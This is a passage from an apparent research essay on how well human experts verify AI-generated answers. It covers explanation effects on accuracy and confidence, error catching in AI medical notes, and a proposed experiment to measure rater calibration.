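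Experts may be harder to impress with fluent writing than small AI models are, though this study did not test that. But the explanation fits the programmers' results. Most of the assertions they judged came with a short comment in plain English, and comments made them no more accurate on average. When the comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, participants were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% when there was no comment. Their confidence nevertheless rose from 3.99 to 4.25, so they felt surer without understanding more. The drop in accuracy was significant only in comparison with accurate comments.

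Explanations were more useful when they contained new information. For mathematics, Zhu and colleagues had a model compare its answer with other attempts at the same problem and point out inconsistencies. For factual questions, they added the results of an outside fact-check. Merely rewording the explanation or making it sound less certain did not help. The olympiad judges also received AI-written lists of possible flaws, which, unlike a persuasive explanation, gave them something to test. They said the lists made them quicker and better at finding errors.

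### How far comprehension research applies to checking

Checking an answer is different from understanding it. A reviewer can understand a claim without noticing that it is false, and she can show that a program is wrong by running it, without understanding the code. She can also work out the answer before she reads the AI's version. Most of the students in the reading experiments could not check what they read in these ways. Their poor predictions therefore don't prove that expert raters are unaware when they have missed something, but they are a reason to test it.

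People catch most errors in some kinds of checking. *For the record*, a review of AI systems that write up medical consultations, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% when people reviewed notes produced by speech recognition. Such errors can be easy to see, because a wrong word often makes no sense in its sentence. The review adds that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, since the reader has to recognize that something is absent. A well-written note that leaves out a symptom contains nothing that looks wrong to the doctor.

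In medicine, the right verdict can also be hard to establish. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* cites a study in which evaluators agreed only moderately on what kind of false statement an AI had made and how dangerous it was. When experts disagree, researchers can't use one expert's opinion to decide whether another was overconfident.

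There is little direct evidence on whether expert raters know which of their verdicts are wrong. The programmers rated their confidence on each item, but the experiment had no real novices. The editors and junior researchers also rated their confidence on each item, but they were judging prestige rather than errors. The referees and the olympiad judges looked for errors but did not rate their confidence. In ordinary work, raters seldom find out what they have missed, so their records won't settle the question either.

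A proper test would give experts and novices the same AI answers, half of them containing one planted error that a computer or a known solution can confirm. Participants would first estimate how likely they were to judge each answer correctly. They would then approve or reject it, rate their confidence as a percentage, and point to any error they found, so that a rejection for the wrong reason would not count as a success. If the experts also judged answers from outside their field, the researchers could compare the same person with and without domain knowledge. They would need to report absolute accuracy and confidence bias at matched levels of difficulty, and calculate gamma separately for approvals and rejections.

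The experiment would need several hundred answers per expert or a great many experts, because good reviewers make few mistakes. If an expert and a novice each judged the same 40 answers, 20 of them flawed, an expert who caught 80% of the flawed answers would wrongly approve four, and a novice who caught 40% would wrongly approve twelve. In a smaller experiment, gamma would therefore be least reliable for the best raters, as it probably was for the most advanced physics students in 1987.
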